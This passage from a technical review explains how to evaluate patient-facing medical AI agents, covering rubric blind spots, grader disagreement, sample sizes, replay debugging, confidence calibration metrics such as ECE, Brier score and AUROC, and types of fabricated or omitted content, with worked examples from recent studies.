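A high rubric score does not rule out a dangerous error. Suppose the reply about flashes also recommended ten times the normal dose of a painkiller. No criterion mentions painkillers, so the score would stay at 67%. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether rubrics miss such errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to questions from three medical benchmarks and had another model insert one clinical error into each answer, leaving the rest unchanged. They then scored both versions with the benchmark's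 rubric.

On all three benchmarks, the original and altered versions most often tied. HealthBench ranked the original above the altered version with an AUROC of only 0.599, and its successor, HealthBench Professional, was close to chance (0.5). HealthBench Professional averages 2.16 criteria per question, against 11.45 in HealthBench, so there are fewer chances for one of them to cover the error. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 of the HealthBench pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that clinicians agreed were important and that rubrics detected least well.

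The errors were artificial, and a model's natural mistakes may be easier or harder to detect. In a second experiment, using pairs of correct and false answers from another dataset, Farrow and colleagues stripped their most detailed rubrics of the criteria that checked specific facts. On the hardest pairs, AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. This suggests that a specific criterion such as "says to use the drops for four weeks" is much better for detecting errors than "gives accurate advice".

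Each criterion should also have a source. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and medical evidence, so that a "correct" reply may reflect a doctor's preference rather than a guideline. *GAPS* presents a competing benchmark, so its criticism may be biased. A local test can easily avoid the problem if the assessor records the guideline or leaflet behind each criterion, with its date, and revises the criterion when the guideline changes.

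### Choosing graders

Doctors often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians and found a split verdict in 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two graders who ticked boxes at random at that rate would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of the time. The usual measure of agreement beyond chance, Cohen's kappa, would then be roughly 1 − 22.5/35 = 0.36, which is modest. (This is approximate because some cases had more than two graders.)

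Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, over whether the model should have asked for more information, and was 25.8% over emergency referrals. These are two of the most important decisions a patient-facing agent makes.

Removing unusually strict or lenient doctors would hardly reduce disagreement, since differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Better-written cases might help a little. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference.

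Because doctors' time is expensive, most large benchmarks use a language model to grade answers. In HealthBench, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with one another, between 55% and 75% of the time. This is reasonable grounds for using it to compare average scores, but weak evidence that it can find rare, dangerous errors, since a grader can match doctors on most criteria and still miss the same kind of dosing mistake every time.

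Other evidence on automated grading is mixed. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.54 between its automated grader's scores and those of two physicians, compared with 0.26 for a baseline grader. When Farrow and colleagues had three models grade the same HealthBench pairs, all three agreed on only 37.7% of them, although each model's most common result was a tie.

A model grader should therefore pass a test before it is used. The assessor plants known errors in otherwise good replies, as Farrow and colleagues did, and counts how many the grader catches. Clinicians should then read every reply that the grader fails, and a random sample of those it passes to find errors it missed. For the most serious criteria, two clinicians can grade independently, with a third to settle disagreements.

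### How many conversations to run

An agent can show no failures in a test and still pose a real risk. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, which is 0.99% after 300 conversations without a failure. The bound is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations without a failure.

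The calculation assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the true failure rate could be about 2% even if the grader flags no failures in 300 conversations.

It also assumes independence, which turns in the same conversation do not have. Once an agent has misunderstood which operation a patient had, several later replies may be wrong for that one reason. If each conversation has *m* turns and ρ measures how alike they are (from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the number of turns that effectively count is

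*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With 30 conversations of 10 turns each and ρ = 0.3, the 300 turns provide only about as much information as 81 independent turns, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 3.6%. But ρ cannot be estimated from a test without failures, so it is safer to count conversations instead of turns. If none of the 30 conversations contains a failure, the upper limit is 9.5% of conversations. Repeating one case, or testing five paraphrases of it, also adds little information because the results are correlated. Such repeats show how consistently the agent handles that case, but new cases are needed to estimate how it handles patients in general.

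The sample should also match the intended use. A thousand routine calls may contain only a few reports of flashing lights, so the assessor should add more of these calls and report their results separately.

### Tracing a failure by replay

During the run, the software should save the model version, its settings, the full prompt, any retrieved documents and the output of each component. The assessor can then replay a failed conversation, changing one thing at a time.

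| Replay | If the error remains | If the error disappears |
|---|---|---|
| The same input, repeated | The error is systematic | It is occasional, so count how often it occurs |
| The model alone, with the exact prompt the system sent | The model or the prompt produces it | Another component introduces it |
| Retrieved text removed or corrected | The model makes the error without the document's help | The document misled the model |
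| Earlier turns corrected | The error arises in this turn | It started earlier, so replay from there |
| Another model in the same system | The prompt, the documents or a weakness common to both models may be responsible | The first model contributes to the error |

In an invented case, a patient says her cataract operation was ten days ago and later asks whether she can stop her eye drops. The agent says yes, although the leaflet it retrieved says to use them for four weeks. In the log, an earlier reply from the agent contains the phrase "now that you are four weeks past surgery". Repeating the same input produces the wrong advice in 18 of 20 runs. Moving the leaflet to the top of the prompt still produces it in 17 of 20. Changing "four weeks" to "ten days" in the earlier reply reduces the errors to 1 in 20. The unsafe advice therefore came from a misstatement two turns before, and the assessor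 should replay that turn next.

Repeating a test is important because a language model's output varies between runs. If an error occurs in 8 of 20 runs before a change and 2 of 20 after it, the change may not have helped, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Substituting a different model gives the least certain result. A stronger model may succeed only because it handles a badly written prompt better, in which case rewriting the prompt might correct the original model's error too. Some failures also have two causes, such as an outdated leaflet and a model that doesn't take the leaflet's date into account. Correcting either one removes the error, so the assessor should keep testing after finding the first change that works.

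### The York symptom checker

A pipeline agent makes this kind of tracing easier, as a small prototype built for the York thesis shows. The user types 1 for abdominal pain, 2 for flashing lights or 3 for visual floaters. When a test user typed "1", the classifier chose flashing lights with a confidence of 0.51, and the agent asked about flashing lights in the past week. A patient with abdominal pain would truthfully answer no, and the agent would record nothing about the pain. The industry expert Aftab interviewed considered a missed symptom like this more serious than a falsely reported one.

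The log shows that the error was in the classifier, since the questionnaire that opened was the right one for the intent the classifier had assigned. Aftab attributes the error to sparse and ambiguous training data. Each intent had only about 15 to 20 example sentences, all written for the prototype, and Aftab takes the low confidence and the confusion between menu numbers as signs that these were too few. This explanation is plausible, but the log alone cannot confirm it. Retraining the classifier on more examples and replaying the "1" would test it directly.

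The error may be due as much to the design as to the training data. "1" means abdominal pain only because the menu assigns it that meaning, so more training sentences about stomach ache would do little to help the classifier interpret the digit. A line of ordinary code linking each number to its questionnaire would remove the error without new training data. Aftab's later prototype, for diabetes in pregnancy, does restrict what users can enter.

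Testing the classifier alone would have given a falsely reassuring result. It got most intents right on separate labelled sentences, but in full conversations the agent chose the wrong next action much more often. In one conversation, a user finished the abdominal questionnaire and typed, "Now I want to check flashing lights." The agent treated this as an answer to a question it had never asked and recorded that the user had flashing lights.

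Another case shows why the answer key needs checking. A user wrote, "I'm worried about some eye discomfort", and the agent opened the flashing-lights questionnaire. Aftab treats this as an unsafe misunderstanding. However, the test log lists flashing lights as the expected intent and mild pain as the classifier's prediction, so the answer key seems to list the unsafe action as correct.

Aftab also plotted a histogram of the classifier's confidence, with separate bars for right and wrong predictions. Many correct predictions had a confidence below 0.7, and several wrong ones were above 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 would have let the "1" through, while a threshold of 0.7 would have stopped it but also rejected many correct predictions. Aftab concludes that a confidence threshold is not a reliable safeguard by itself. Because the prototype was so small, the histogram can't be used to estimate how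 other classifiers behave. The next section covers how to measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

### Failures attributed to the interaction

Some researchers doubt that a better model would remove most failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied a large public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the first version (March 2026), they report that 78% of failures were invisible, meaning the user gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. They class 91% of failures as involving the interaction between user and model, and estimate that 94% of those would persist with a more capable model.

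If this held for health agents, replacing the model would do little to improve safety, and an assessor should concentrate on how the agent asks questions and checks what the patient wants. AIPatient Arena offers some support for this, since even the newest models tested rarely followed up on uncertain answers.

Both percentages are less certain than they look because they come from a single model, Claude Opus. It read 1,044 failed conversations and judged whether each failure came from a lack of ability or from the interaction, and whether a better model would still fail. It answered that a better model would "probably" still fail in 90% of cases and "definitely" in only 4%. The 94% is therefore mostly a guess about how other models would behave, and no other model had answered the same prompts at that stage.

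"Interactional" failures can still be partly the model's fault. In the most common pattern, present in 79% of failures, the model answered instead of asking for clarification. Developers can change this behavior through training or instructions, so it counts as a model-induced fault in a safety assessment.

The share of failures that were invisible also depends on conversation length. Nearly two thirds of the conversations had only one user message, so the user had no later turn to complain in. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 54.7%. The conversations were in English and covered general topics such as software and creative writing, so they don't provide a failure rate for medical advice.

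A revised version of the paper includes a more direct test, which applies the model substitution from the replay table on a large scale. Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 of the original single-message prompts to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original replies to under 10%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all failures would persist. Answering without asking for clarification also became less common, falling from 39.5% of replies to 21.7% with Claude Sonnet. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible.

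The true improvement may be smaller. The annotator, Claude Opus 4.6, was far more capable than the models behind the original replies, but it was one of the four newer models being tested and in the same class as some of the others. It may have missed mistakes that it would have made itself.

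## Measuring overconfidence

To measure overconfidence, an assessor needs to know whether each test answer is correct and how confident the model was in it. Graders judge correctness. Confidence is harder to measure because a chatbot's reply usually contains no confidence score, and different ways of producing one can give very different results for the same answer.

An assessor can check two properties of a model's confidence scores, and a model can have either one without the other. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct, so about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

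### Obtaining a score

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, used one prompt to ask for an answer to a multiple-choice question, with an explanation, and a second to show the model its own answer and ask for a rating from 0 to 100. This method needs only one short extra call and works with any product, but the rating is generated text and depends on how the request is worded. For example, the second prompt asked the model to rate its "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant certain, so a model that took the word literally would reverse the scale.

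Stated scores also bunch near the top. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate their answers from 1 to 10. Grok 4 rated 69.2% of its answers 10, and GPT-4o mini rated 84.0% of its answers 9. Scores that vary so little are of little use for separating good answers from bad ones.

Token probability gives a confidence score without asking the model to state one. In a multiple-choice test, the software reads the model's raw scores for the letters A to D at the point where it writes its answer, and applies softmax to them. The probability of the chosen letter is the confidence score. This works only if the developer makes the raw scores available, and Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) could not get them for GPT-5 in *When Confidence Fails*. The method also suits free text poorly, because the probability is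 split between different wordings of the same advice, such as "take two tablets" and "you should take two".

The two methods can give very different results. On questions from which Tahermazandarani and colleagues had removed the correct option, Llama-3-8B's stated confidence averaged 97%, while its token probabilities averaged 28%. The most probable of four options can't be below 25%, so either the model gave the options nearly equal probabilities or there was an error in reading the scores. For GPT-4o, the averages were 86% and 88%.

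A third method repeats the question and counts how often the model gives the same answer. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, ran every question 20 times, with the random variation in the model's output switched on. The share of runs that gave the most common answer is one score. Another takes account of how the remaining answers are spread. If *k* is the number of options and pᵢ the share of runs that chose option *i*, it is

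1 − *H* / log₂ *k*, where *H* = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_k log₂ p_k)

*H* is the Shannon entropy, which is zero when all runs agree and highest when their answers are spread evenly across the options. With five options, the runs A, A, A, B, B score 0.58 and the runs A, A, A, B, C score 0.41, although the most common answer makes up 60% of both.

Repeating a question is slow and expensive. GPT-5 took 71 seconds on average to answer one ultrasound case once, and about 29 minutes and 128,000 tokens to answer it 20 times. Running the calls in parallel would shorten the wait but not lower the cost. Han and colleagues think roughly ten runs are enough, which is affordable in a test before release but slow for a patient waiting for a reply.

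### Grouping answers by meaning

Counting identical answers works for the letters A to E but not for sentences, so semantic entropy groups replies that mean the same thing. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) credits the method to a 2024 paper by Farquhar and colleagues. The software generates several replies to one question, and a smaller language model then compares them in pairs. Two replies go into the same group if each one implies the other. If p_c is the share of replies in group *c*, the semantic entropy is the sum of −p_c × ln p_c over all the groups.

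Suppose an assessor asks an eye clinic's agent ten times how long to use the drops after a cataract operation. Seven replies mean four weeks, two mean two weeks, and one tells the patient to stop when the eye feels better. The semantic entropy is 0.80. If all ten replies meant four weeks but no two had the same wording, the semantic entropy would be zero. Entropy calculated from the exact wordings would be at its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, and would wrongly suggest great uncertainty.

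Ten replies form 45 pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 comparisons, in addition to generating the replies. The smaller model can also group replies wrongly. An assessor should test the model on pairs of replies that differ only in a dose or the word "not", because merging "5 mg" with "50 mg" would hide an important disagreement.

A long reply may contain both correct and incorrect claims, so one score for the whole reply is of limited use. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a way to score each claim separately. The software generates 25 further replies and checks whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim's score is the entropy of the distribution of replies across those three groups.

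The main weakness of every method based on repetition is that a model can make the same mistake each time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all have the same meaning as the original wrong answer. If the agent says "two weeks" every time, because it learned the wrong rule or its leaflet is out of date, the semantic entropy is zero no matter how many times the question is repeated.

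*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports results for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. The test used just five replies per question, so the score is coarse, but the paper's explanation that models repeat popular mistakes with confidence is convincing. Popular mistakes are also common in medicine, so an assessor should include some in the test.

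Semantic entropy can also be high when nothing is wrong. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (2024) points out that a question may have several adequate answers with different meanings. For example, an agent asked for a gentle exercise for a stiff back might suggest walking, swimming or stretching. The measure is therefore best suited to questions with one correct answer, such as those about a dose or a waiting time.

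### Confident wording

Patients read a model's replies but rarely see its confidence scores, and the wording can sound more certain than the score. For example, a model may attach a confidence rating of 60 to a reply that begins, "Yes, that is perfectly safe." Evaluations therefore need to measure the confidence expressed in the wording separately.

To measure how confident replies sound, an assessor can show them, without the answer key, to two or more raters and ask how certain a patient would think the agent is, from 0 to 100. The assessor can then compare these ratings with the share of correct replies, as with any other confidence score. Raters should score each part of the advice separately, because the appropriate level of certainty may differ within a reply. For example, "This is probably harmless, but have your eye examined today" is tentative about the cause and firm about the action,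 and both levels of certainty may be right.

Standard disclaimers should not count as expressions of doubt. If every reply ends with a reminder that the agent is not a doctor, the reminder can't help a patient tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one.

Shin and colleagues write that models delivered serious errors "with absolute linguistic authority", but they measured the rating from 1 to 10, not the wording, so their results don't establish this. Wording does appear to influence people. Boie and colleagues cite a 2024 study as evidence that users rely less on a model's answers when it expresses uncertainty.

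### Four measures, one example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.95, and 48 of those are correct (80%). It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.70, and 26 of those are correct (65%). Overall, 74 answers are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, weighted by the number of answers:

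ECE = 0.60 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.40 × |0.70 − 0.65| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11

A perfect ECE is zero. ECE doesn't show whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so it should appear next to the signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Here the gap is 0.85 − 0.74 = +0.11, which indicates overconfidence.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

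(48 × 0.05² + 12 × 0.95² + 26 × 0.30² + 14 × 0.70²) / 100 = 0.20

More than half of this total comes from the 12 wrong answers at 0.95, because squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. A lower Brier score is better. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true estimate of the probability that it is correct.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 74 right and 26 wrong answers form 1,924 pairs. In 672 of them (48 × 14) the right answer has the higher score, and 940 are ties, so

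AUROC = (672 + 940/2) / 1,924 = 0.59

This is only a little better than chance.

The rate of high-confidence errors is based on the number of wrong answers given at or above a chosen confidence. At a cut-off of 0.90, there are 12 such errors among the 100 answers, or 12%. They make up 20% of the 60 high-confidence answers and 46% of the 26 errors. Published studies use all three denominators, so readers have to check which one a percentage refers to. Because the sample is small, the true rate among all answers could plausibly be from about 7% to 20%.

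### Why one measure is not enough

Two other models with the same 74 right and 26 wrong answers show how the measures can conflict. One gives every answer a confidence of 0.74. The other gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one.

| Confidence scores | ECE (ten equal bins) | Brier score | AUROC | High-confidence errors (0.90 or above) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70, as above | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 12% |
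| 0.74 for every answer | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.99 if right, 0.90 if wrong | 0.23 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 26% |

The model in the middle row has the best ECE, the best Brier score and no high-confidence errors, but its confidence scores don't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. The model in the bottom row does worst on three measures, but a reviewer who checked every answer scored below 0.95 would catch all its mistakes. An assessor who looked only at ECE would choose the model with the less useful confidence scores.

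Real results can look like the middle row. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for several confidence methods, using Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. One method had an excellent ECE of 0.013 but an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. The method with the highest AUROC, 0.638, had an ECE of 0.242.

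The Brier score depends on calibration and discrimination, but also on how hard the questions are. In the 100-answer example, the score is 0.192 for the overall mix of right and wrong answers, plus 0.015 for miscalibration, minus 0.005 for the difference in accuracy between the two groups. The 0.192, which is most of the score, would be the same for any model that got 74% right. Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore hard to compare.

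ECE depends on the choice of bins. Suppose 50 answers at 0.92 are all correct, and 45 of 50 answers at 0.98 are correct. In a single bin from 0.90 to 1.00, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so ECE is zero. Splitting the bin at 0.95 raises ECE to 0.08. Small samples also raise ECE. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 0.80, their accuracy will differ from 0.80 by about 0.10 on average, by chance alone. A report should give the number of answers in each bin and a confidence interval.

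### Results on medical questions

*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models and found that they were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The test used 655 licensing-exam questions from five specialties, each in its original form and two rewordings, for a total of 1,965. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. Llama-3-70B had the largest difference, 59.5% against 53.6%. For GPT-4o, the second most accurate model, the averages were 64.4% and 59.0%. If GPT-4o's confidence scores were roughly bell-shaped, this difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.60.

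GPT-4o was underconfident on average in this test, with an accuracy of 73.8% and a mean confidence of 63%. Tahermazandarani and colleagues found it overconfident on another set of exam questions, with an accuracy of 78.4% and a confidence of 90.9%. The studies also differed in how they asked for confidence. Omar and colleagues had the model divide 100% among the four options, while the later study asked for a single number. A calibration result may therefore not hold for a product that asks for confidence in another way.

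Boie and colleagues tested six models on MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Each model answered 100 questions from each of 20 specialties, and the results are averages across specialties:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
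| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but only fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. Calibration also varied by specialty, with an average ECE of 0.041 for questions about skin and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. An overall figure can therefore obscure poor calibration in one specialty. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance may account for part of that difference in ECE.

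The paper also wrongly infers from an ECE of 0.10 that at least one recommendation in ten is confidently wrong. A model that assigns 60% confidence to every recommendation and is right half the time has an ECE of 0.10 but makes no high-confidence errors. An assessor has to count high-confidence errors directly.

Shin and colleagues used questions closer to those patients ask. They generated 2,000 questions, such as where exactly a finding is in the body, from 200 radiology reports from a Boston hospital. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with details such as the patient's age and insurance and once without. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded all 12,000 answers from 1 (a clinically significant error) to 3 (accurate and complete).

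The lowest grade went to 146 answers, and the models had rated 129 of these, or 88.4%, at 8 or more out of 10. By model, the counts were 7 of 7 for Grok, 106 of 113 for GPT-4o mini and 16 of 26 for Claude. (The abstract gives the total as 131, which does not match these counts.)

The 88.4% is not very informative, because the models gave nearly every answer a high rating. It is more useful to check whether highly rated answers were more likely to be adequate. For GPT-4o mini, 16.1% of the highly rated answers were inadequate (grade 1 or 2), the same as its rate for all answers, so the rating was practically useless. Claude's low ratings were rare but somewhat informative. The published rates imply that it rated only about 3% of all its answers below 8, compared with 10 of its 26 worst errors. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a low rating from Claude was a reason to check the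 answer again.

The grading has weaknesses too. Radiologists checked 1,200 of the answers, and their final verdicts agreed with the automated grader in 90.5% of cases. In disputed cases, they read the grader's reasons before reaching those verdicts, so the agreement is not fully independent. The grader also gave full marks to two answers that the radiologists considered seriously wrong. Two is not negligible, because the sample contained only about 15 serious errors if they were as rare there as in the full set.

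### Comparing the methods on the same cases

Han and colleagues applied several confidence scores to the same 94 ultrasound quiz cases, each with images, a short history and a choice of diagnoses. They also devised a hybrid score that multiplies the share of runs that gave a particular answer by the average confidence stated for it. If option A is the answer in 12 of 20 runs, with an average confidence of 80%, it scores 0.6 × 80 = 48. The option with the highest score becomes the final answer, and its score becomes the confidence.

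| Model | AUROC, stated (first run) | AUROC, agreement | AUROC, hybrid | ECE, stated (first run) | ECE, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.740 | 0.767 | 0.176 | 0.098 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.790 | 0.826 | 0.208 | 0.122 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.668 | 0.676 | 0.340 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.468 | 0.356 |

No method was best for every model, so an assessor has to compare them on the model in question. A single stated confidence percentage discriminated at least as well as 20 runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it was close to useless for Gemini 3 Pro, where repeated answers were much better. With 94 cases, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for GPT-5's hybrid AUROC runs from 0.668 to 0.866.

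The hybrid score is better calibrated partly because it multiplies a confidence by a share below 1, which can only lower the confidence. This reduces ECE when a model is overconfident, but on easy questions it could make a well-calibrated model underconfident. The researchers also designed the score after seeing the data, and they say it needs testing on other cases.

Good calibration on text questions does not guarantee good calibration on tasks with images. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best calibration in the exam study, with an ECE of 0.060, but its stated-confidence ECE on ultrasound was 0.340. The smaller ultrasound sample may explain part of the increase, but the model's accuracy also fell from 88.6% to 48.9%, and its confidence did not fall as much.

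### Newer models

Developers have since replaced all the models in these four studies, so the results apply to past products. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is a more general test of 15 models, including some newer ones, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid.

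Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both of which now have successors, had the lowest Brier scores, at 0.103. Guessing at random among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models, at 0.367. A developer who switches to a smaller, cheaper model from the same family should therefore repeat the calibration test.

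The best models were less overconfident, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. But none of the questions was medical, and a model that is underconfident on these questions may still be overconfident about drug interactions.

### Taking a decisive fact away

All these tests supply the facts needed for an answer, or at least a correct option to choose. Patients often leave out something important, so systems should be tested separately on questions with missing information.

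A parent might ask how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish child. The full version of the message includes the child's age and weight, and a reduced version omits both. A sound reply to the reduced version asks for these details or states no dose. The assessor also needs a control version that keeps the age and weight but omits an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the child's school. Two clinicians should confirm that nobody could safely recommend a dose from the reduced version, since doctors often disagree about when a model should ask for more information.

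The result is the difference between the reduced and control versions. In a hypothetical test with 50 such cases, one agent asks for the missing fact in 35 reduced messages but also in 30 controls, where the parent has already supplied it. Another asks in 30 reduced messages and 2 controls. The second agent asks less often but is far better at telling when the fact is missing. If an agent answers instead of asking, the assessor can compare its confidence in the same way. Confidence should fall in the reduced version and stay about the same in the control.

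Tahermazandarani and colleagues ran a related test on 500 MedMCQA questions. They replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which counted as the right choice. The table shows how often the models chose it and how confident they were. It also shows the percentage of all answers that were confident errors, meaning wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.8.

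| Model | Confidence, original | Confidence, option removed | Chose "insufficient information" | Confident errors, original | Confident errors, option removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.809 | 0.691 | 19.2% | 3.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.909 | 0.863 | 38.2% | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.901 | 0.871 | 36.8% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.908 | 0.970 | 15.6% | 22.2% | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.987 | 0.998 | 23.8% | 49.8% | 76.0% |

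GPT-5 chose a wrong option about four times in five, more often than GPT-4o, but its confidence fell the most and it made the fewest confident errors. Which of the two is safer depends on the system around the model. If a clinician sees the confidence score, GPT-5's lower scores could prompt a check. If a patient sees only the answer, GPT-4o's more frequent abstention helps more. (The paper is inconsistent about Llama-3-8B. One table gives its rate of wrong answers as 79.8%, which is lower than its rate of confident errors and so cannot be right.)

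This test removed the correct answer from the options but left everything needed to work out the diagnosis in the question. "Insufficient information" was therefore not strictly true, and "none of these" would have been more accurate. A model that knew the missing answer might have picked the nearest alternative for that reason, so the abstention rates are weak evidence about how a model would treat an incomplete history.

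The study also added warnings to the complete questions, for instance that some clinical details might be missing. Confidence hardly changed, which the researchers treat as a failure to account for uncertainty. But no details were missing and accuracy hardly changed either, so a well-calibrated model should have kept about the same confidence.

Withholding real clinical information gives a more realistic test. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models had to propose a differential diagnosis (a list of possible causes), then choose tests, make a final diagnosis and plan treatment. They were weakest at differential diagnosis, with failure rates often above 80%, and strongest at final diagnosis. According to a press release from the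 hospital group Mass General Brigham, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the relevant information.

The 80% failure rate reflects a strict rule for scoring lists, under which an answer failed if it left out any correct option or included any incorrect one. The models did not necessarily miss the patient's illness in four cases out of five. On the study's accuracy measure, differential diagnosis was about 21 percentage points below final diagnosis, a much smaller difference. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, so the same models might do better in ordinary use.

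Rao and colleagues conclude that the models settle too early on a single answer where a doctor would keep several possibilities open. Their results fit that explanation, but they collected no confidence scores, so they could not distinguish a model that was sure of the wrong causes from one that listed them with appropriate doubt. Researchers repeating the study could ask each model at every stage for the most likely diagnosis and its probability. Confidence should be low when the model has only the patient's complaint, and at each stage it should match the share of these diagnoses that are correct.

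## Measuring fabricated and omitted content

Calibration tests score each answer as right or wrong. A chatbot's reply to a patient is harder to score because it may contain nine correct statements and a tenth that is made up. It may also contain nothing false but omit a warning the patient needed. To measure fabrication and omission, assessors have to decide what to count, then examine the contents of each reply.

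### Five kinds of error

The errors below need different checks. The invented examples involve an eye clinic's agent and a patient who had a cataract operation ten days ago.

| Kind of error | Example | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction of medical knowledge | "New flashes are a normal part of healing" | A current guideline or drug label |
| Contradiction of the record or conversation | "Since you have no allergies", when the record lists penicillin | The record and the earlier turns |
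| Invented reference | A patient leaflet that nobody ever published | The publisher's list or a library database |
| Acceptance of a false premise | The patient asks how often to use "Ocuvantrin" drops, which do not exist, and gets a dose | A drug register, for each item the patient names |
| Omission | An accurate explanation of flashes that does not tell the patient to have the eye examined today | A list of required content, written before the test |

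A pharmacist who compares replies with drug labels will catch a wrong dose but miss a reply that overlooks the patient's allergy, because drug labels contain no information about individual patients. One statement can also belong in two categories. If the record lists a penicillin allergy and the agent recommends amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, the advice conflicts with both the record and medical knowledge. The assessor can assign it to both categories but should count it once in the total.

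### Where published taxonomies overlap

*Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) defines a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. It describes 12 types under five headings: factual errors, outdated references, spurious correlations, incomplete chains of reasoning, and fabricated sources or guidelines. Each type comes with an example, which makes the list useful for training raters.

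The taxonomy is less useful for counting errors, because one error can fit several types. Some types name a cause (memory, bias), some a subject (procedures, research) and some a task (diagnosis, treatment decisions). Its example of an "input-conflicting" hallucination is recommending amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy, but this also fits the "decision-making" type, which covers unsuitable treatment based on misread data. A made-up "2023 HPC guideline" is classed as a memory failure, but it is equally a fabricated source.

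Two other schemes divide the errors differently. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (Allaf and Ozcan, 2026) uses seven categories for errors in orthodontic advice. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) uses only two for errors in mental-health advice.

| Kind of error | Kim and colleagues | Allaf and Ozcan | Ni and colleagues |
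|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts medical knowledge | Several types, including factual, procedural and decision-making | Superseded claims, wrong numbers | Hallucination |
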